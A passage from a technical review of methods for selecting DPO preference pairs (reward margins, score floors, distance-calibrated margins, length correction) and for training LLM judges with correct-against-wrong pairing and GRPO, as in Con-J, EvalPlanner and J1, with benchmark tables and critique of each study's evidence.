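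To find out which candidates were to blame, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and took seven of them: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and training each of the four models on each kind of pair gave 84 policies. In most cases the best pair was $m+2d$ over $m-2d$, which brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.2%. A smaller run with 400 candidates gave these length-controlled win rates for the same model:

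| Chosen | Rejected: lowest | $m-2d$ | $m-d$ | $m$ | $m+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| $m+2d$ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% |

Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two deviations below it worked about equally well. Rejecting a response that scored close to the chosen one worked badly, and pairing the highest-scoring response with a rejected one at $m+2d$ gave only 28.4%.

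The decline in highest-against-lowest pairing comes from the lowest-scored responses, so an overrated top candidate can't explain it. Replacing the highest response with the one at $m+2d$ raised the win rate by 1.6 points in one column and lowered it by 2.7 in another. Replacing the lowest response with the one at $m-2d$ raised it by 7 and 11 points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the worse models trained on pairs of extremes to overfitting, since those pairs gave the lowest training loss. They also offer a derivation in which the gap between extreme rewards grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss saturates. However, the derivation uses the reward model's scores in the loss, while DPO uses only the policy's implicit rewards, so it doesn't settle whether overfitting is the cause. Another possibility is that the worst of several hundred responses is often a rare kind of failure,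 such as an answer that breaks off or repeats itself. The policy seldom makes such mistakes, so it would learn little from avoiding them.

With eight candidates, the two-deviation rule almost always picks the lowest-scoring response, as it does here with R7, because the lowest of eight lies on average only 1.4 deviations below the mean. For smaller budgets, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest of five random samples and choosing the highest of all the samples. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $m-2d$. It lies on average about 1.2 deviations below the mean, but the difference hardly matters because the sweet spot is so broad. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

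The improvement required eighty times as many samples. With 400 candidates, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 45.2% in the researchers' own run with five. The SimPO paper, which introduced another preference-training method, had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates and the ordinary highest-against-lowest rule. The gain is therefore about one to four points, depending on which five-candidate result is the baseline.

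### Margins and score floors

A minimum margin drops pairs whose scores are too close to trust. Its size can be based on the noise in the scores. If each judgment has a random error of 1 point and each response's score averages four judgments, a margin of 1.4 points is about two standard errors of the difference between two scores. A fixed margin discards more prompts in later training rounds, because the candidates grow more alike.

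He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *AIR* whether a margin can also be too wide. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, on 30,000 pairs per experiment. Each prompt had eight responses, four from the policy itself and four from a pool of other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 9. Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained on pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 scored 1.3 points higher than those trained on pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.4 points higher than those trained on pairs with a margin of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, training on the wide-margin pairs lowered the score by 11.8 points.

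The researchers' explanation is that narrow margins are noisy and wide ones too easy. Another possible explanation is the mix of models in the pool. Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6 points, while all the others averaged between 5.5 and 7.1. The rejected responses in wide-margin pairs therefore probably came from Phi-3-mini unusually often, and a policy can learn to avoid one model's quirks without learning much about quality. This would also explain why wide margins did no harm in the Sweet Spot experiments, where all the candidates came from the policy, until the rejected response was an extreme outlier.

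Every margin rule can select a pair whose chosen response is poor, and a floor on that response's score, $s_w\ge\tau$, helps exclude such pairs. For example, R3 over R7 has a moderate margin of 2.7, but R3 is wrong about why ice floats. He and colleagues compared training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with training on pairs where it scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of margins the same. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs did 9.4 points better on average and 17.1 points better on Arena-Hard. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because a floor removes every prompt on which no response scored well.

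These comparisons set good data against deliberately bad data, so they exaggerate what a developer would gain. When He and colleagues applied their rules to an ordinary data set of 14,000 pairs, adding the moderate margin raised the average by 0.45 points, and then adding the floor raised it by another 1.36.

One of their results seems to contradict the case for averaging judgments. Policies trained on a single score, taken at temperature 0, did 1.9 points better than policies trained on the average of five sampled scores. The researchers attribute this to the consistency of the single score. An implicit minimum margin may also have helped, because two whole-number scores are either tied or at least a point apart, whereas averaging allows pairs with a margin of 0.2. If so, averaging with an explicit threshold would do at least as well as the single score.

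### The chosen response's quality or the gap

Two studies from 2025 reach nearly opposite conclusions about what makes a pair useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues) concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the quality of the rejected one is secondary. Geng and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two responses can be enough to make a pair useful, even if both are mediocre. Both studies trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so a difference in starting models can't explain the disagreement.

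Pan and colleagues begin with theory. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, and the trained policy reproduces the chosen responses. The researchers infer that the quality of those responses limits what DPO can achieve.

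But developers usually set $\beta$ to about 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones give an example, and the reference model does so half the time. The formula then multiplies the odds of an example by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300, so the fully trained policy would nearly always give one. Real training stops long before that point, but the formula still allows a policy to go far beyond its chosen responses, as Geng's model did when it turned nearly every word into a heading.

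The experiments are stronger evidence. A reward model scored several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and Pan and colleagues built data sets that differed in the chosen response's average score and in the gap. Each result is the average of three training runs:

| Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
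| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The first two rows use the same chosen responses, as do the next two. Widening the gap added 1.4 points in one pair of rows and 0.8 in the other. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 8.7 points (first row against fifth) and 7.1 (fourth against sixth). The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap, in a comparison that supposedly holds chosen quality constant. But the scores of the chosen responses differ by 0.6 and 1.4 in that comparison, so the gains of 0.8 and 1.4 points are more reliable estimates of the gap's effect.

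Evidence that the quality gap within a pair matters comes from Geng and colleagues, who took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the original Tülu 3 data. The model trained on these pairs still averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for one trained on the original data and 57.2 before preference training.

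They then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The benefit of better chosen responses also levelled off once the model that wrote them was about as good as the policy. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the policy, helped less than expected from their score gap. Training on pairs from the 72B model and either the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than before. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

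The two sets of findings agree more than their conclusions do. Both show that a score gap between the chosen and rejected responses is necessary, that widening it soon stops helping, and that poor chosen responses hurt training. The remaining disagreement is whether the quality of chosen responses still matters above the policy's own level, and much of the evidence that it does comes from responses below that level. In He and colleagues' test of the floor on chosen scores, the policy's own responses averaged 6.7, so the group with chosen scores of 6 or less taught it to prefer answers worse than its usual ones. Many of the weaker responses in UltraFeedback come from 2023 models and may also be worse than what the policy being trained usually produces.

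The quality of the chosen responses also determines whether a developer needs pairs at all. Plain SFT on Pan and colleagues' best responses reached 35.8%, close to the 36.5% that DPO reached with the same responses chosen and the worst ones rejected. Geng and colleagues found that SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the policy, and that DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than SFT on responses from the 72B model. A developer whose candidates all come from the policy has no responses from a stronger model, and so probably needs pairs. A reasonable rule in that case is to choose a response that is at least typical of the policy's good responses and require a clear gap between it and the rejected one, without extra effort to widen the gap.

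### Differences other than quality

A gap in scores doesn't show how else the two responses differ. He et al. found that the best pairs matched one response from the policy with one from another model, beating pairs from the policy alone by 2.6 points and pairs from other models alone by 1.4. Self-preference bias can also affect the scores in such a mixed-source pool. But the mixed pairs worked only if either source could supply the chosen response. When the policy's response was always the chosen one, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. When it was always the rejected one, the average fell to 15.9, below the untrained model's 16.9. A policy trained on such pairs can satisfy the loss by learning which model wrote a response, and if its own responses are always rejected, it learns to avoid writing the way it normally does.

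Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that penalises irrelevant differences. The distance-calibrated reward margin of a pair is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(s_w-s_l)-0.5}{e+p+1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $e$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The selection rule takes the pair with the highest value.

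In the ice example, suppose R4 and R5 differ in 12 tokens and by 5 in log-probability. Their margin of 1.5 gives a numerator of 0.32 and a DCRM of $0.32/18=0.018$. R6 and R7 have a margin of 7.3 and a numerator of 0.50, but they share almost no text. With 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 50, their DCRM is 0.001. If every other pair differs in at least 60 tokens, none can exceed 0.008, so the rule selects R4 over R5. This pair isolates one factual error, which is the kind of difference DCRM is meant to find. But DCRM sets no minimum quality for the preferred response. The rule passes over the two best answers here, and it would do the same if R4 were poor.

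The effect of the margin depends on the scale of the scores. ArmoRM's margins in the study averaged about 0.03, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. On a scale from 0 to 9, a margin of 4 already gives 0.48 out of a possible 0.50, so the rule would depend on little besides distance. A developer with such scores should divide them by a constant first.

Huang and Goyal tested the rule on UltraFeedback prompts, with five candidates from each source model. The baseline for a single source was highest against lowest. For two sources it was one response from each model, with the reward model deciding which was better. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

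| Source of candidates | Llama-2-7B: baseline | DCRM | Llama-3.2-1B: baseline | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.1% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last row overstates the benefit of DCRM because its baseline did not select among candidates at all. In the other rows, the gains range from zero to about two points, close to the benchmark's sampling error, though they are all in the same direction. The rule helped least when the candidates were Llama 2's own responses, which were already very similar.

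An ablation on the same Llama 2 data gives limited support for the distance terms. Removing the reward margin lowered the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, as expected, since the remaining rule selects only for similar texts. Removing the edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.1 to 14.6. Across all the data sets in the study, the correlation with the gain from training was 0.59 for DCRM and 0.43 for the reward margin alone.

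The clearest evidence that irrelevant differences do harm comes from labelling one set of pairs in two ways. When the reward model labelled the Gemma and Mistral pairs, Llama-3.2-1B reached 20.0%. When Gemma's response was always chosen because Gemma is the stronger model, Llama reached only 10.3%, below its 14.2% before training. The model trained on these labels had picked up Gemma's habits, including its emojis. Always choosing the stronger model's response worked well for Geng and colleagues, perhaps because their two models belonged to the same family and wrote in a similar style.

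### Several pairs per prompt

Taking one pair per prompt wastes most of the candidates, but taking the widest few pairs tends to reuse the same response. In the ice example, the four widest margins all have R7 as the rejected response. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, dealt with this in a pipeline for models that read images. The policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, writes 32 responses per prompt, and a judge marks each one against a checklist written for that prompt. Every item carries a weight from 1 to 3 and earns no, half or full credit, and the median of three judgments counts. Five rules then pick the pairs:

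1. The chosen response must have full credit on the essential items, with at most one half credit, and must not repeat itself or mix languages.
2. The rejected response must fail at least one essential item or have half credit on at least two.
3. The weighted totals must differ by at least 5 points.
4. Of the pairs that remain, the four with the widest margins go into the data.
5. No response may appear more than twice.

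The researchers changed one rule at a time and measured the average score on their own benchmark, where the untrained model scores 59.5:

| Variant | Average |
|---|---|
| All five rules | 61.0 |
| Random margins of at least 5 instead of the widest | 60.8 |
| Narrowest margins of at least 5 | 60.0 |
| No limit on reuse | 59.3 |
| No rules on essential items | 58.4 |

Picking the widest margins added only 0.2 points over picking at random, which agrees with other evidence that the size of the gap matters little once the gap is clear. The rules on essential items added 2.7 points. They set a minimum for the chosen response and a maximum for the rejected one, and unlike a threshold on the total score, they prevent a response from making up for a basic error with many small merits. When either these rules or the limit on reuse was removed, training left the model slightly worse than before.

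The same problem arises whenever a score adds up several qualities. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained dialogue models on two scores between 0 and 1, one for progress on the task and one for emotional tone. A reply that scores 0.9 for tone and 0.2 for progress has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 on both, so a rule based on the average would pick a warm reply that gives little help. MINT ranks eight candidates by the lower of their two scores, pairs the highest with the lowest, and drops the pair if the difference is too small. In emotional-support conversations, the average of the lower score rose from 0.37 for the SFT model to 0.64. The judge that measured this gain also gave the scores used to pick the pairs, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases rather than better support.

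### Correcting for length

If a judge favours long responses, the chosen responses will be longer on average than the rejected ones under any rule that looks only at scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* corrects for this by treating responses with similar scores as equally good and using length to decide between them. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen response is the shortest one that satisfies

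$$s\;\ge\;S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}),$$

and the rejected response is the longest one that satisfies

$$s\;\le\;S_{\min}+\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}).$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives highest against lowest. At $\rho=0.5$ the two bands meet, so useful values lie below that.

For the ice question, the scores range from 1.5 to 8.8. With $\rho=0.1$, the top band contains R6 and R2, and R2 is chosen because it is less than half as long as R6 and scored only 0.3 lower. The bottom band contains only R7, so the chosen response is still much longer than the rejected one. With $\rho=0.4$, the bands are wide enough that the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one. R1, at 90 tokens, is chosen and R3, at 300, is rejected, but R1 scored 2.8 points below the best response.

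The researchers tested the rule in the fourth and last round of a Self-Rewarding model, starting each time from the model after round three:

| Training in round four | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model after round three) | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| $\rho=0$ | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
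| Length filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

The rule clearly controls length, but its effect on quality is uncertain. When $\rho$ increased from 0 to 0.3, the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.1 points, which could be chance, and the raw win rate fell by 4.2 points. Simply filtering by length did worse on both measures than no further training.

One round may understate the benefit of the length rule, because small increases in length add up. In the original Self-Rewarding loop, answers more than doubled in length. With the length rule, they stayed between about 1,900 and 2,100 characters through all four rounds. But the right value of $\rho$ depends on the judge. The Self-Rewarding model needed 0.1 to stay near 2,000 characters in the last round. The Meta-Rewarding model, which had also trained on its own judgments, needed 0.4. Without the rule, its answers were 2,212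 characters long.

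## Picking a judge's own judgments when the right verdict is known

When a gold label shows which of two responses is better, the developer has the judge compare them several times and checks each verdict against the label. A judgment with the right verdict becomes the chosen one, and one with the wrong verdict becomes the rejected one. The developer then trains the judge on these pairs with DPO.

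Suppose a judge compares two nearly identical answers to the ice question, one of which gets a fact wrong. Out of eight judgments, six favour the correct answer and two favour the wrong one. Any of the six can be chosen and either of the two rejected, so there are twelve possible pairs. The label only needs to identify the better response, so nobody has to write a model judgment or grade a rationale. A developer can create the label by making one response worse on purpose. The rule treats every label as correct, although some are wrong.

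### Con-J

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used this rule to train Con-J, a judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. They had about 120,000 pairs of answers to text-creation tasks and 50,000 each for mathematics and code, all with human labels. The method works as follows:

1. The untrained model judges each pair of answers eight times at temperature 1. Each judgment consists of a rationale followed by the number of the better answer.
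2. A program compares the verdicts with the label. Judgments with the right verdict are positive. Those with a wrong verdict, or with no clear verdict, are negative.
3. Positive and negative judgments form up to four pairs, the most that eight judgments allow if each appears only once.
4. The model then receives two prompts with hints. One states that the truly better answer is better and asks for a rationale, and the other states the opposite. The two resulting judgments form another pair.
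5. DPO trains the model on all the pairs, using the ordinary prompt without the hint.

The published algorithm adds a hinted pair for every item, which guarantees a contrast even when all eight judgments agree.

The ablation shows how often each version's verdict matched the human label. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
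| Without DPO (SFT on correct judgments) | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Imitating correct judgments added less than two points in every domain. Ye and colleagues explain this with an example. One correct judgment may fault the logic of the first answer and pick the second, while another, on a different pair, faults the second in the same words and picks the first. A model that imitates both judgments learns the phrasing they share, but not which answer to fault. When DPO compares two judgments on the same item, both contain the shared phrasing, so it trains mostly on what differs.

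Hints added 11.1 points in text creation and 7.6 in mathematics. The gain of 1.9 points in code was not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping unanimous items, because the version without hints also trained on fewer pairs.

A reward model that Ye and colleagues trained on the same labels scored close to Con-J in mathematics (84.8%) and code (69.4%) but three points lower in text creation. Con-J had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a misleading pattern. The researchers rewrote some of the mathematics answers so that the correct one was always wordier, or always more conversational, then tested the judges on answers with the opposite pattern. Con-J outperformed both the reward model and a version of Con-J that gave verdicts without rationales once the pattern affected more than about a fifth (style) or a third (wordiness) of the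 training data. On unaltered test data, the versions with and without rationales were about equally accurate.

### EvalPlanner

A judge can err by checking the wrong things or by checking the right things badly. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, a method that separates deciding what to check from doing the checking. The judge first writes a plan, which may include criteria, test cases or a worked solution. It sees only the user's instruction at this stage, so the plan can't favour either response. The judge then carries out the plan on both responses and gives a verdict.

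For each item, the researchers sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order, for a total of forty judgments. Within each plan and order, they paired every judgment that reached the right verdict with every one that reached the wrong verdict.

The correct verdicts were known without human labels. For 17,588 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a model altered the prompt and answered the altered version. That answer counted as the worse response to the original prompt. For 4,141 mathematics problems, an answer key separated right solutions from wrong ones.

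The researchers intended DPO to improve both the plans and their execution, but pairs built this way can't teach planning directly. If $z$ is the plan and $e$ the rest of the judgment, the log-probability of the whole judgment is

$$\log\pi(z,e\mid x)=\log\pi(z\mid x)+\log\pi(e\mid z,x).$$

When the chosen and rejected judgments share a plan, the term for the plan is the same in both and cancels in the DPO loss. The loss then contains no preference between plans, and only the SFT stage before DPO trains the model to write them. The paper's text describes pairs that differ in both plan and execution, but its formula pairs judgments that share a plan. A developer who wants DPO to improve the plans should also pair judgments that have different plans.

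EvalPlanner raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 93.9%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can judge correctly despite differences in style, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.0%. But on the hard reasoning pairs of JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the right response in both orders of the pair, it rose only from 50.3% to 50.9%. With the newer Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 48.6% to 56.6%.

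Saha and colleagues ran their ablations with 2,500 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training of Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| On verdicts alone, without reasoning | 86.2% |
| SFT on correct judgments | 86.8% |
| SFT, then DPO: 3 plans, 4 executions each | 88.8% |
| SFT, then DPO: 5 plans, 4 executions each | 89.3% |
| SFT, then DPO: 5 plans, 8 executions each | 90.5% |

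As with Con-J, most of the improvement came from the contrast between right and wrong judgments. Sampling more judgments also helped, probably in part because it produced more pairs. The model also did better when it could plan freely, scoring 86.8% after SFT, compared with 83.9% when its plans were restricted to a list of criteria and 84.8% when they were restricted to verification questions.

Sampling new judgments from the improved judge raised accuracy more than adding items to a single round of training. One round of DPO reached 92.3% accuracy on 5,000 items and 92.5% on all 22,000. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 items first, then on the improved judge's judgments of the other 17,000, accuracy reached 93.9%.

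### When every judgment agrees

An item on which every judgment is right offers nothing to reject, and an item on which every judgment is wrong offers nothing to choose. If each of $n$ independent judgments is right with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one pair is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

If every right judgment is paired with every wrong one, the average number of pairs per item is $n(n-1)\,p(1-p)$. For eight judgments:

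| Chance that a judgment is right | Items with at least one pair | Average pairs per item |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 57% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 99% | 14.0 |
| 90% | 57% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.6 |

The training set therefore shifts towards items on which the judge is unsure. An item that the judge gets right half the time contributes about 25 times as many pairs as one it gets right 99% of the time. Capping the pairs per item reduces this imbalance, but items whose judgments all agree still contribute no pairs.

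Losing the easy items does little harm, since the judge already handles them. Losing the items it always gets wrong does more harm, because they reveal its systematic errors. If a judge always prefers the longer of two answers, every item with a worse but longer answer drops out, and the remaining pairs contain no evidence against preferring longer answers.

Position bias can disappear from the data in the same way. Suppose a judge always picks the first response, so its verdicts are all right when the better response comes first and all wrong when it comes second. EvalPlanner pairs right judgments with wrong ones separately for each order, so this judge would produce no pairs. Pairing across orders wouldn't help, because DPO needs both judgments to answer the same prompt, and swapping the responses changes the prompt.

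Con-J's hints are one remedy, since a hint lets the model write a judgment for the right answer even if it would almost never do so without one. But the hint gives away the conclusion, so the model may invent a rationale to justify it. EvalPlanner drops every item without a correct judgment. For the DPO baseline they compared with their reinforcement-learning judge, Xu and colleagues kept items on which all twenty judgments agreed, but trained on the verdict alone.

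A developer can also choose harder items. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers in both orders. When it was right both times, they used its judgments as SFT data for a new judge, RISE-Judge. They kept the other items for DPO and sampled six judgments of each from the SFT-trained judge. Accuracy on RewardBench was 87.7% after SFT alone and 92.7% after both stages, compared with 87.0% for the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Increasing the number of DPO pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 made no clear difference.

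The experiment didn't include DPO on an equal number of ordinary items, so it can't show how much the harder items helped. Items on which GPT-4o disagrees with the label are also more likely to be mislabeled. Still, the trained judge, RISE-Judge, was useful for picking DPO pairs. A policy that scored 7.20 out of 10 on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, rose to 7.40 after DPO on pairs picked by GPT-4o and to 7.60 on pairs picked by RISE-Judge.

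### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

The main weakness of correct-against-wrong pairing is that it checks only the verdict. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and when it is right, the rule can mark its worthless rationale as chosen.

In a simple model, a judge choosing between two responses either reasons soundly and is always right, or guesses. If its overall accuracy is $a$, guesses make up a share of $(1-a)/a$ of its right verdicts. This share is 11% at 90% accuracy, a third at 75%, and two thirds at 60%. At 53.6%, the accuracy of the untrained Con-J in text creation, it is 87%. Lucky guesses are therefore most common at the start of training, when the judge samples its first pairs. They would be less common for a judge that scores responses from 0 to 5, since a random score is right only one time in six.

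In this model, training still favours sound reasoning on average, because every rejected judgment is a guess and only some of the chosen ones are. But when both judgments in a pair are guesses, the verdict is the only relevant difference, so DPO makes the right verdict more likely without improving the judge's reasoning.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the rationales from five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments. As the verdicts became more accurate, GPT-4o rated the rationales as more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. The researchers suspect that consistency fell because the labels supervise only the verdict.

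In one of their examples, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line complete 350 metres a day for three days, and the problem is to find how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. The first answer is 700 metres, the result of a subtraction error. The second is 475 metres, which is correct. Con-J's rationale described the first answer as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as slightly simplified and also correct, but Con-J judged the second answer better. GPT-4o gave the rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness and the lowest of three grades for consistency with the verdict. The pairing rule would still label this judgment as chosen, so DPO would reinforce the false statement about the first answer along with the correct verdict.

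The fall in average consistency could partly reflect more neutral rationales rather than more contradictions. GPT-4o graded whether the tone of each rationale matched the verdict, and it gave a middle grade to rationales with no clear tone.

Rationales from the better-trained versions did contain useful information. Giving them to the untrained model improved the accuracy of its verdicts about as much as giving it rationales from GPT-4o. Some disagreement between rationale and verdict may be acceptable to a developer who only needs verdicts to pick training pairs. It is a bigger problem if people read the rationales to check the judge, because the stated reason may have little to do with the verdict.

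### Rewarding every judgment

During 2025, several groups moved from pairs to online reinforcement learning. The judge writes a group of judgments for an item, a program gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the judge before it writes the next group. Most of these groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the choice of a pair with a comparison to the group's average. If $R_i$ is the reward of judgment $i$, its advantage is

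$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the ice example, each of the eight judgments gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the six right judgments therefore gets an advantage of 0.58, and each of the two wrong ones gets −1.73. All eight contribute to training, and each judgment with the rarer outcome has more weight.

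GRPO doesn't solve the problem of unanimous items, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the verdicts. But the judge samples new judgments as it improves, so an item it always got wrong at first can become useful later.

Xu and colleagues' method, which compares rewards across both orders of the responses, also recovers some unanimous items. If a judge always picks the first response, the method gives its right judgments an advantage of 1 and its wrong ones −1, whereas grouping each order separately would give them all zero. However, training with this comparison alone left accuracy on JudgeBench unchanged.

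The same researchers compared several training methods, starting each time from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge. The results are the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, on JudgeBench and on the researchers' own set of 1,483 reasoning pairs:

| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| SFT | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.0% | 41.3% |
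| GRPO across both orders (J4R) | 56.9% | 45.0% |

The DPO judgments in this experiment came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from the judge itself. That model was only about 50% accurate on JudgeBench in Saha and colleagues' tests, so its judgments were of little use for training. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on a judge's own judgments did better than DPO on another model's judgments, but it doesn't test the rule used by Con-J and EvalPlanner.

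Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made a fairer comparison. They used GRPO on the same 22,000 items as EvalPlanner and started from the same Llama models:

| Benchmark | 8B: untrained | EvalPlanner | J1 | 70B: untrained | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% | 53.0% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
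| RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2% | 45.3% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% |

PPE consists of human votes and of pairs with a known right answer, and FollowBenchEval tests whether responses meet a list of constraints. J1 beat EvalPlanner by an average of 5.6 points with the 8-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 with the larger one, where DPO did slightly better on RewardBench. J1's leads with the larger model on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval could be due to chance, since these benchmarks have only 350 and 205 pairs. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE's correctness questions is less likely to be due to chance, because that set has 12,700 pairs.

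Another J1 experiment suggests how much results vary between training runs. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the reward for right ones. This should have had almost no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. But accuracy rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Differences of a few points on the small benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the training method.

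The prompt is unlikely to explain J1's lead, since J1 performed about equally well when given an EvalPlanner-style prompt with a separate plan. Reinforcement learning on the judge's own samples therefore seems to have a real advantage for smaller judges and a modest one for larger judges.

Reinforcement learning can also train a judge whose judgments are hard to sort into right-and-wrong pairs. If the label only identifies the better of two responses, a pointwise score of 7 is neither right nor wrong. J1's pointwise version scores the two responses separately, and both judgments receive a reward if the better response gets the higher score. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this judge ranked 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. The pairwise version trained on the same data was correct in both response orders on 42.0% of pairs, or 45.4% when the reward also required consistency between the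 orders. At 70 billion parameters, the pointwise and pairwise versions tied at 60.0%.

The choice of training items matters here as it does for DPO. J4R was trained only on mathematics and logical reading questions, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness and safety fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. A weaker starting model given the same training improved from 72.4% to 76.5%.

### Learning from written reasons

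Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that rewarding the verdict has become the dominant way to train judges. Like correct-against-wrong pairing, this method has the weakness of giving every word of a judgment the same credit, whether the word helps name the decisive criterion or belongs to a false claim about one of the responses.

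Human annotators often write a sentence or two about why they preferred a response, and verdict-based training ignores these reasons. Hong and colleagues used them to create a teacher from the judge itself. The judge writes a judgment without seeing the annotator's reason. The same model then reads that judgment with the reason in its prompt and calculates, at every position, how likely each possible next token now is. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards these:

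$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big)$$

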